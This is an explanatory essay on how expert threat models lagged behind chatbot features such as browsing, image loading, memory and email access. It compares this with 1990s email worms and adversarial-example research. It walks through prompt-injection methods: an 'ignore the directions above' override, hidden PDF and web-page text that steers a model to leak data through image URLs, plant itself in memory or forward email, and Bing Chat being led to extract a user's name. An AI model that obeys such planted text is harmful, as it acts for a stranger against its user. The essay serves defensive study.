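# Why expert threat models of AI systems lag behind what deployed products can do

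## What a threat model is, and what a product adds to a model

A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what the defenders assume to be safe. Security engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software, and specialists now write them for products built on large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. Between 2023 and 2026, chatbots that had only returned text to one user gained the ability to open web pages, load images, remember earlier conversations, run code and act in a person's email account. In several documented cases, specialists kept reasoning about a text-only chatbot after the product had gained such abilities.

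### The parts of a threat model

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes a threat model as "a view of the application and its environment through security glasses". Its method consists of four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the result was good enough. A wrong answer to the first question makes the other three answers unreliable, because engineers can reason correctly about a product that is no longer in use.

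A blog, the example used in MDN's *Threat modeling* guide for web developers, illustrates the parts of a threat model. The assets are whatever an attacker would want to obtain or damage, such as unpublished drafts, readers' email addresses and the owner's password. The attacker might be a spammer or a personal enemy of the owner. The entry points are the places where an outsider can interact with the system, here the comment form and the login page. A trust boundary is a line that data or commands cross when they pass between parties that are not equally trusted. A stranger's comment crosses one when the blog displays it in other readers' browsers. The assumptions might include that the hosting company is honest or that only the owner can publish. MDN warns developers that their list of assumptions will probably be incomplete.

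A threat model's assumptions can become false over time, and OWASP recommends writing them down so that someone can check them later. Suppose the blog's owner starts letting commenters embed pictures from other websites. Each reader's browser now contacts servers that a stranger chose, although the threat model may still describe the old blog accurately. A threat model is out of date in this sense when the system or its attackers have changed enough to make an assumption false and nobody has rechecked it, which can happen even if the original work was careful.

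OWASP also offers a test for when to revisit a threat model. If the architecture and the structure of the data stay the same, and no new processes or data flows appear, the answers to "what can go wrong" will probably hold. Otherwise, engineers should reopen the question. Web browsing, image loading, memory, code execution and account access each add a data flow, so by this test each called for a new review before launch. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* applies the same idea to AI products. It advises teams to study the system as it actually operates, rather than the simplified version in the design documents. This includes how the software assembles prompts and memory, which outside sources it takes in, which tools it can call, and where a human must approve an action.

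### Model, deployed system and affordances

"Model" has two unrelated senses here. In what follows, the word on its own means the language model.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Software runs it repeatedly to produce a reply. The model itself does not open web pages or send email. When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The deployed system is the model plus the prompts, tools, memory, display software, network access, accounts and users around it. Someone who reasons about a product as though it only received and returned text is using the bare-model picture.

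*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction. It comes from Apollo Research, a London organisation that audits AI systems. Its "AI system" is somewhat narrower than the deployed system defined above, since it covers the model, the developer's prompts and any database from which the software retrieves text. Even these additions can matter a good deal. In the paper's example, a model may have no skill at hacking, but a developer who puts the manual for a piece of hacking software into its prompt may produce a system that does.

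Internet access and code interpreters go under another heading, affordances, by which they mean the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available. They then separate three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
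- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to obtain more.

A system may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but without an internet connection it lacks the contextual capability. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself. With a browser, it could find a calculator site and get the sum right. Six-digit addition would then be a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

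Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. A new affordance enlarges the first two sets but leaves absolute capabilities unchanged. A company can therefore make a product more dangerous without changing the model's weights, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine proposed changes in affordances. Similarly, a laboratory test of a model without tools measures its contextual capabilities in the laboratory, while customers may be using a system with many more.

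The framework concerns catastrophic risks, and its definitions describe what a system could do without mentioning outsiders. A security engineer also has to ask who chooses among those capabilities, because prompt injection may give that choice to someone other than the user.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which built on examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. GPT-3 was an OpenAI model that developers could pay to use in their own software. A developer could make a translation service by putting a fixed instruction, "Translate the following text from English to French", before the user's text. Goodside entered text that told the model to ignore the directions above and produce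 a joke phrase, and GPT-3 did. He then added a warning to the instruction that the text might contain tricks, but the attack still worked.

That is the direct kind, in which the attacker types into the product. Little is at stake for anyone except the developer. In indirect prompt injection the attacker never touches the product and plants the text in something that the model will read on another person's behalf. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the case of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes some of its staff under an initial.)

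Neither kind is quite the same as a jailbreak, in which users try to talk a model out of its own safety rules. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that jailbreaks and injections call for different threat models. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection, where the attacker uses whatever power the user has given the product.

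Engineers have fixed similar weaknesses in some older technologies. Telephone exchanges once took their control signals over the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands. The phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Attackers could also type SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form and have the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for a version of GPT-3 with separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

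The problem arises because a language model receives the developer's instruction, the user's request and the stranger's document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. David C writes that there is no data and there are no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can wrap the document in markers and label it as untrusted, but the markers are also tokens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

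Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Imagine an ideal detector that sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is

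P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' representations lie, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap at all). With TV at 0.98 the best detector still errs 1% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. For raw token vectors the overlap is plain fact. For the later stages of computation, where the model has mixed in position and context, Pant and colleagues assume it. They add that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same message.

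So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. One way around the theorem is an external policy engine, a separate program that decides whether a tool may run and that the model's internal states do not control. This program is part of the deployed system, so an analyst who looks only at the model will miss the best defences as well as the worst dangers.

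Training does lower the success rate of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes teaching models to rank instructions by how far they should trust the source. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, and that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average.

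Low figures like these depend heavily on whether the attacker can try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web-browsing agents, first used fixed injections, which worked on at most 4% of 1,024 tasks. When it allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with the text revised along the way, success rose to about 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against five other models. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a swarm of cooperating AI agents to write injections for 100 scenarios. The most resistant model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries and in 66 at the full budget of up to 320. They had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker's goals were harmless tool calls, so the results measure the model's resistance, not the safety of any product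 on sale. A real attacker may also get fewer tries at a given victim, but can practise on their own account.

In August 2026, OWASP put prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications for the third time running. It did so despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

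### One document in four products

The consequences of a successful prompt injection depend on the product. Suppose a user receives a PDF from an unknown supplier and asks an assistant to summarize it. White text on the white page contains four instructions: praise this supplier, put the user's words into an image URL, store these instructions in memory, and forward the user's email. For simplicity, assume that the model always complies as far as it can, and that the model and the document stay the same while the product varies.

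In a plain text box, the user gets a summary that flatters the supplier. The attacker has influenced one answer, much like the candidate with the doctored CV. The instruction about images produces only a line of odd characters on the screen, and the last two instructions at most make the model falsely claim to have done something. The attack ends with the conversation, and no data reaches the attacker unless the user can be persuaded to send it, for example by clicking a link.

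Now suppose the product loads images. Chat products render the model's text as a formatted page, and if the text contains an image address, the display software fetches the image. If the model writes an address on the attacker's server with the user's words added to the end, the request for the image sends those words to the attacker. The image can be invisible, and the user doesn't have to click anything. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data out of the system, and the attacker can use it to read any text the model was given, including other documents in the same conversation. The model's output is the same string of characters as in a product that doesn't load images, so a tester who examined only the model would find no difference between the two products.

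Memory, the second addition, stores information from one conversation and puts it into later ones. The stranger's orders now come back each time the user opens a new chat, even if the user has long since deleted the PDF. The attack can therefore affect conversations that had not taken place when it began. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations, analyses a real flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, through which a planted memory and an invisible image together sent all of a user's subsequent conversations to an attacker's server. Without image loading, the same memory would have given the attacker a lasting bias in the answers but no data. Defenders therefore have to examine how features can be combined in an attack, as well as each feature separately.

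With an email account connected, the fourth order takes effect. The attacker can have the assistant search the mailbox and forward what it finds, and no longer needs the image trick to get data out. Fortune (2025) gives the example of hidden text on a web page that tells an agent to share a user's emails, and Kurakin and colleagues describe a PDF that makes an email assistant delete the user's messages. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the same tools could do. Security engineers call a program that uses its authority for the wrong person a confused deputy. Because a mailbox also receives password-reset links, the user's other accounts may have become reachable, in the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, although nobody connected them to the assistant.

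Real products have controls that make this harder. The display software can be limited to loading images from an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses, and the assistant can ask before it sends anything. These controls are also outside the model, and engineers add them only if their threat model includes the route the controls would block.

### Three delays

Three intervals help describe how far a threat model lags, each measured from the day a company launches a feature. The delay to recognition ends when the company accepts that the risk is real, the delay to repair ends when it closes the route to harm, and the delay to the next product ends when it applies the lesson to later products.

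In a hypothetical case, a company launches an image-loading feature in January. In March a researcher reports that it leaks data, but during triage, the first sorting of incoming reports, the company closes the report as not a vulnerability. In June the company recognizes the vulnerability, and in September it restricts images to its own servers. The next January it releases a coding assistant that loads images from anywhere, which it fixes in April. Counting from the first launch, the company takes five months to recognize the vulnerability, eight to fix it, and fifteen to fix it in the next product.

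OWASP advises reviewing a threat model whenever the system changes. Following that advice would make the first interval zero, because the review would come before the launch. A long delay to recognition therefore departs from the profession's own written practice, and that judgment doesn't depend on hindsight.

In practice, these dates are hard to establish. An outside researcher may see a danger months before the company does, as in the invented case, so the date of recognition depends on whose recognition is counted. Companies announce launches but seldom say when they changed their minds about a danger. Repairs may also be partial. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, fixing a product closes one route out of it but leaves the model as easy to inject as before. The third interval can stay open indefinitely, because a company that has fixed one product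 may release the next with the same route in it.

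## Up to 2022: what specialists modelled before chatbots had tools

Email went through a similar change in the 1990s. Experts gave users advice that was correct for plain-text messages, and people kept repeating it after mail programs began to do more than show text.

### How reading an email became dangerous

In December 1994 a warning spread that an email called "Good Times" would erase the hard drive of anyone who read it. The Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), the US Department of Energy's computer-security response team, investigated and found that the warning was a hoax. CIAC's *THE "Good Times" VIRUS IS AN URBAN LEGEND* (1994) explained that a virus can spread only if a program runs, and that reading a message does not run it. The team limited its statement to viruses known "as of this date" and noted that attachments had carried malicious programs before.

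When the hoax returned the next spring, CIAC (1995) stated the assumption behind its advice, which was that in ordinary mail programs ("typical mail agents") the characters in an email "are displayed, not executed". It also described an exception. On a PC running MS-DOS in text mode, a message could contain invisible codes that reprogrammed a key, so that pressing it later issued a command, such as one to delete files. The trick did not work in Windows or in most mail programs. This was a careful threat model, and because it stated its assumption, anyone rereading it a few years later could have checked whether that assumption still held.

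People who passed the advice on tended to leave out its conditions. The Abbey Newsletter's *That "Good Times" Virus is a Hoax, After All* (1995) quoted a librarian who considered it "technically impossible" to catch a virus by reading an email. *Email Viruses & How to Respond* (1998), a mailing-list message, still told readers in capital letters that this was not possible, except through macros and attachments.

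By then some mail programs could display messages written in HTML, the language of web pages. Netscape's mail reader could do this in 1995, and on 8 April 1997 Microsoft announced Outlook Express, which could receive, edit and send such messages. Web pages can contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. A mail program that uses a browser to display messages may run scripts too, and if it does, CIAC's distinction between displaying a message and executing it no longer protects the reader.

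Some people noticed early that mail programs could run code sent in a message. In the spring of 1998, a columnist who had worked at the antivirus company McAfee dismissed another version of the hoax in the Linux Documentation Project's *The Answer Guy* (1998), but added that some newer mail programs ran JavaScript by default and advised readers to turn it off. The columnist also warned about images that a mail program fetches automatically, since the request reveals the reader's location to the sender's server. Chat products that load images make the same kind of request. That June, researchers at Oulu University in Finland reported that Outlook and Netscape's mail program mishandled attachments with very long file names. Keeping the preview pane open could be enough to run an attacker's code, according to GCN (1998), a trade paper for government computer staff. In August, a reader of Route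 Fifty (1998) asked whether "fiction has become fact".

On 8 November 1999 someone emailed a worm called BubbleBoy to the antivirus company Network Associates. *New BubbleBoy E-mail Worm an Industry First* (Stroud, 1999) described an HTML message with a hidden script. Internet Explorer ran the script when Outlook Express used it to display the message. The script called Scriptlet.Typelib, a Windows component that can create and change files, which Microsoft had wrongly marked as safe for scripts to use (CERT/CC, *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control*, 2000). BubbleBoy used the component to write a file that changed the computer's registered owner to "Bubbleboy" and mailed the worm to everyone in the address book. The user only had to highlight the message in the inbox to trigger this. In CBS News' *'Bubbleboy' Virus Infects PCs*, a Network Associates spokesman said the worm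 broke "one of the long-standing rules", that infection required opening an attachment.

BubbleBoy appeared 31 months after Microsoft announced Outlook Express and about 19 months after the columnist's warning. Unusually, Microsoft had offered a patch for the component ten weeks before the attack, in its security bulletin of 31 August 1999. The bulletin's summary described the danger as a web page that could do anything on a visitor's computer that the visitor could do, and an attacker could also send the same page by email.

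The old advice arguably did little harm in BubbleBoy's case. In *The Bubbleboy who Cried Wolf*, a retrospective from about 2001, Rothman found that only three people had reported the virus to the WildList, a regular tally of viruses in circulation. He blamed antivirus companies for the alarm. He also wrote that no later virus had used the method, but this was wrong. CERT/CC, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, had been receiving reports since late February 2000 of a worm called kak, which exploited the same component and also ran when a user viewed a message. Kak caused 17.9% of the virus incidents recorded in April 2000, according to figures from the magazine *Virus Bulletin* cited in Kaspersky's *Script Viruses Approaching* (2000). The patch was eight months old by then, and many users had not installed it.

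The experts of 1994 were right. Kabay, a professor of computer information systems, writes in the column *Virus Hoaxes* that the original claim was impossible at the time, but that within a couple of years documents could do harm through macros in Microsoft Word. The experts' advice was not updated when a new feature in the mail program made it wrong, though the message could still look like ordinary text to the person reading it.

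### The perturbation threat model

Machine learning security specialists had a simplified picture of the threat well before chatbots became popular. For much of the 2010s they worked on classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return a label. Researchers had discovered that they could make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. An input designed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example.

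The standard threat model turns this into a mathematical problem. Let x be an input that the classifier f labels correctly. The attacker looks for a change d, the perturbation, such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. One common norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

Suppose a tiny image has four pixels with brightness x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and subtracts a further 0.3. It answers "stop sign" if the result is positive, as it is here:

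0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1.

With ε = 0.05, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05. The best choice is to darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two, so d = (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05). The result becomes

0.55 − 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.3 = −0.1,

and the classifier no longer sees a stop sign. If ε were 0.02, the attacker could lower the result by at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and no permitted change would work. The attack gets easier as images get larger, because the small changes add up. In an image of 10,000 pixels with a rule of the same kind, changing every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, would move the result by 40.

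In a real neural network the attacker can't read the right direction off the formula so easily. The usual method is to compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether a little more brightness would make the model's error larger or smaller. The attacker then looks for

d* = arg max L(x + d, y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and L, the loss, measures how badly the model does. Researchers report how often the model is wrong on test images after this attack. Because the search is only approximate, a model can look robust when the attack was merely weak. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. Some papers even reported better results against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which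 makes no sense if the tests are sound, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker.

Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn input instead of choosing one, may alter it only slightly, and often knows the model's internal workings. The attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label or, in some versions, one particular wrong label. The defender has to publish a model first and then withstand any attack that follows.

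The rules also assume that the system consists only of the classifier f, so whatever happens after f returns its label lies outside the problem. This assumption made the problem tractable and gave researchers a number to compare. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons unrelated to security to study the problem, but they object to papers that claim to make real products safer.

### What real attackers do

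Gilmer and colleagues, at Google Brain and Princeton, found the standard rules in well over fifty papers. They then looked for a real product that someone would want to attack under those rules, but found no compelling case in which the attacker needed a change that nobody could see. They sorted the cases they did find by what the attacker is free to do. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture. A spammer must deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

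Stop signs were perhaps the most common motivating example in this literature. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern for it and hope that the pattern works in different light and from different angles. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier. Wind can also knock signs over, so the car's designers already need control software that copes with a missing sign. A classifier perfectly robust to small perturbations would not help, because there is no sign in the picture to classify.

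The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. In the four-pixel example, moving every value one place to the right, and the last one to the front, changes pixels by up to 0.3, six times the permitted amount. But a one-pixel shift in an ordinary photograph is hard to see. An attacker who only cares about going unnoticed therefore has many options that the standard rules forbid.

A different kind of evidence came from companies. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, 18 of them with more than a thousand employees. At each they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked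 the right tools to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction puts it at 25 of 28.)

The interviewers also showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering private data from the model) | 4 |
| Backdoors hidden in the model | 4 |
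| Membership inference (finding out whose data trained the model) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks through software dependencies | 0 |

The numbers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice. The attack studied in those fifty-odd papers still came close to last. I would be careful about reading this as a ranking of real dangers, because the sample left out startups and contained ten cybersecurity firms, and respondents may have named attacks they had heard of. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016.

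The interviews suggest that in many companies nobody was responsible for the point where the model met the rest of the product. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already been hardened against such attacks. Another respondent rented models from a cloud provider and expected the provider to handle the problem. Academic researchers were mostly studying the model f, although work on spam and malware filters had long been more realistic, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge.

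*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a similar result from Boenisch and colleagues, whose 72 participants had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritized getting the product to work.

In 2022 Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, made the objection in the title of a position paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons to expect the same for attacks on software that watches network traffic for break-ins. An outsider can't see the model's gradients and usually can't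 send it test queries, but can make simple changes blind, with almost no effort.

The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers don't publish their methods and a defender who sees only the finished input may be unable to tell how it was made. But the argument about effort doesn't depend on such cases, since an attacker has little reason to attempt an elaborate trick if an easy one works. Grosse and colleagues studied the same gap with the help of practitioners in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), and argued that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they would in practice.

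The standard threat model was therefore too generous to attackers in giving them access to the AI model's internals, but too strict in ruling out most of what a real attacker would try first.

### The first prompt injections

Riley Goodside's attack on GPT-3 in September 2022, which Willison named prompt injection, does not fit the perturbation model well. Goodside computed no gradient, and he didn't have to disguise his instruction as a small change to someone else's text. Gilmer and colleagues would have called this an unconstrained input. But even their broader scheme assumes that the attacker wants a wrong label. A translation service that prints a joke has followed the attacker's instruction instead of the developer's, which is not a labelling error.

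Within days, Twitter users tried the attack on a working product, a bot run by the company remoteli.io that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. People got it to accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and to threaten other users, according to Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022). It also proposed overthrowing the Biden administration if the government did not support remote work. On 15 September, in a tweet that The Decoder reproduced, the bot revealed its instructions to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we".

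This looked minor under an ordinary threat model. The bot read public tweets and posted public replies, and its only private data was its short prompt. An attacker could at most obtain that prompt and embarrass the company, and the owner could end the attack by switching the bot off. A news story that Willison (2022) linked to on 16 September called the attackers "pranksters", which was a fair description in this bot's case.

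Willison, however, wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), posted the same day, that his amusement was turning to "genuine concern". He knew how to prevent SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script on a website that then runs in other visitors' browsers, but he knew no reliable remedy for prompt injection. He wanted to build software on language models and to be confident that he could secure it before he released any. His concern was therefore about products that developers had yet to build, and the harmlessness of the Twitter bot did not resolve it.

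In a later conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, he said people often confuse moderation, which tries to stop a model from saying bad things, with security, which has to stop an attacker from using the model to leak private data or trigger tools. The bot had almost nothing to leak and no tools beyond its ability to post, so in September 2022 the two problems looked much the same, and a specialist who treated prompt injection as a source of rude tweets would have been right about that product. That judgment depended on nearly the same condition that CIAC had described for email in 1995, that software displayed the text and did not act on it. The condition began to fail for chatbots in 2023, when companies released assistants that could fetch and read web pages written by strangers.

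## 2023: assistants that read web pages

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, answered from what its model had learned in training, so an attacker had to type into it or persuade a user to paste something in. Bing Chat searched the web before answering and put text from the pages it found into the model's input, next to the user's question. Anyone who could publish a web page could now write part of that input. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the same change, from conversations between one user and one AI to conversations that may include material from many sources.

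In an early, accidental case, a user had published a critical post about Bing Chat. When someone then asked the chatbot to look the user up, it found the post and was hostile towards the user from then on. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a comment about Bing Chat on the forum LessWrong that giving a language model retrieved documents amounts to "downloading random new unsigned blobs of code from the Internet" and running them. Greshake later quoted the comment in *Compromising LLMs using Indirect Prompt Injection*.

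### The assumption that the attacker is the user

*More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 23 February, sixteen days after Microsoft's announcement, and discussed the hostile replies. It noted that work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the user carries out the attack, and it introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone else.

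Their threat model covers how the attacker's text reaches the assistant, what control it gives the attacker, what happens to the user's information, and who the victim is. An attacker can leave instructions on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve them, or send them in an email that an assistant will read. The result may be a single unwanted tool call or lasting remote control. The victim may be a user, a programmer, or an automated system that nobody is watching, such as a spam filter.

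This attacker needs no access to the model and computes no gradients. Greshake and colleagues cited the position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues on how real attackers behave, and suggested that machine-learning security researchers might have ignored this easier kind of attack.

The team could not yet use Bing Chat in Germany. Abdelnabi said in the CyberWire podcast episode *A dark side to LLMs* (2023) that they did all the experiments and wrote the paper in one week. The team built their own chat application around text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Its prompt described tools for searching, fetching a web address, reading the user's current page, sending email and reading an address book. The tools could not reach any real website or mailbox, and returned text that the team had prepared.

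In one test, the user asks about Albert Einstein and the application retrieves a mock Wikipedia article. The team had hidden an instruction to search for a particular keyword in a comment, which a browser would not display. The instruction took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input, or 1.8%. The search returned a second set of instructions, and the model answered the user in a pirate accent, a harmless substitute for what a real attacker might want. With this two-step method, an attacker has to hide only one short sentence on the public page. In another test, the assistant read an incoming email, looked in the address book and forwarded the message to everyone listed there, much as BubbleBoy had spread in 1999.

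The attacks were unreliable on this model. It often failed to ask for the user's name, or to pass it on, until the team made it repeat the injected command in its own replies. An attack on GitHub Copilot, a product that suggests code to programmers, was much less effective in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check whether products on the market were vulnerable. An engineer who read only this version could reasonably have called the danger unproven.

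### Tests on Bing Chat

The team soon got access to Bing Chat. On 1 March Willison (2023) linked to their first demonstration and called chatbots that read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble". In May the team published a revised paper under a new title, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023).

Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar where, if the user allowed it, the model read whatever page was open. The team put hidden instructions in web pages stored on its own computer, opened them in Edge, and chatted as an ordinary user would. It also connected its mock application to GPT-4. The revised paper sorts the attacks into six classes:

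| Class of threat | What the assistant did | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coaxed out the user's real name in order to pass it to the attacker | Bing Chat and the mock application |
| Fraud | Told the user to verify an account to claim a gift card | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommended malicious links, or forwarded the injected email to all contacts | Bing Chat (links), mock application (email) |
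| Intrusion | Fetched new orders from the attacker's server, stored the injection in memory, or suggested altered code | Mock application (orders and memory), GitHub Copilot (code) |
| Manipulated content | Denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or left out a chosen newspaper | Bing Chat |
| Availability | Timed out on pointless background tasks, or spoiled its own search queries | Bing Chat |

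In one session, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans, work and pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive online community. The name was encoded in the link's address, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. The injected prompt told Bing Chat to be persuasive without raising suspicion but suggested no topic or technique. Abdelnabi told CyberWire that the attacks worked much better on GPT-4 than on the older model.

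Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it complied when it read one on a web page. The researchers inferred that Microsoft filtered users' messages and the model's replies but not the text the model retrieved. They could observe the product only from outside, so they may have been wrong about how the filters worked. But one would expect this behaviour from a company that had planned for hostile users and not for hostile web pages.

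Microsoft's best-known restriction from those weeks also concerned conversations with the user. In mid-February, it limited chats to five replies in response to newspaper reports of unsettling conversations. The limit did nothing about instructions in a web page, which could take effect in the first reply.

The Bing Chat tests had limits too. The researchers planted nothing on the public web, to avoid harming other users, so they did not show that Bing's search would find a malicious page and pass it to the model. Mark Riedl, an academic, had already provided some evidence that it would. He added white-on-white text to his profile page asking Bing to call him a time travel expert, and Bing did. The researchers also did not measure success rates, although they wrote that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. They could not test ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Several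 attacks needed the user to believe the chatbot and click a link, and some of the false answers were easy to spot.

### OpenAI's plugin announcement

In March 2023 OpenAI began offering plugins to a small group of ChatGPT users. The plugins connected the model to a web browser, a code interpreter and outside services. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, supplied the first outside plugins. In its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI distinguished a model with plugins from a language model by itself, which it wrote can only "emit text".

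OpenAI had also hired or assigned people to attack the system before release, a practice called red-teaming. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. OpenAI therefore knew of the general danger before the launch and gave it as one reason for releasing plugins gradually.

OpenAI made some of the safeguards strict. Code that ran in the interpreter could not reach the internet. The browser could only make GET requests, which fetch pages from a server, and could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this restriction on the browser reduced certain risks without eliminating them. It keeps an assistant hijacked by injected instructions from filling in an order form, but a GET request can still carry private data in its URL. Greshake and colleagues had pointed out a month earlier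 that merely reading pages could leak data this way.

In the announcement, OpenAI reviewed its own plugins one at a time. For the browsing plugin, it discussed unreliable sources and objectionable content but not instructions hidden in a page. It described the retrieval plugin, which could search a user's files and emails, as having no external effects. That was accurate for the retrieval plugin alone, but users could enable several plugins in one conversation, and another plugin might well be able to send out what the retrieval plugin had found.

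### Willison's warnings that spring

People often questioned how much of a problem prompt injection was when Willison raised it with them. In his 14 April essay *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) agreed that it hardly mattered for an application that shows its output only to the person who typed the input. But once the model can trigger tools, he wrote, prompt injection turns "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

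One of Willison's examples was a developer's prototype assistant that read and answered email. By default, nothing would stop it from obeying instructions in a message. He worried most about combinations of plugins. He had written a plugin that let ChatGPT query a database, and he imagined someone using it alongside an email plugin. A stranger could then send an email instructing ChatGPT to look up customer records and put them in the address of a harmless-looking link. Willison tested part of this by typing the request himself, and ChatGPT ran the query and produced the link. The test did not show that an email could trigger the same steps.

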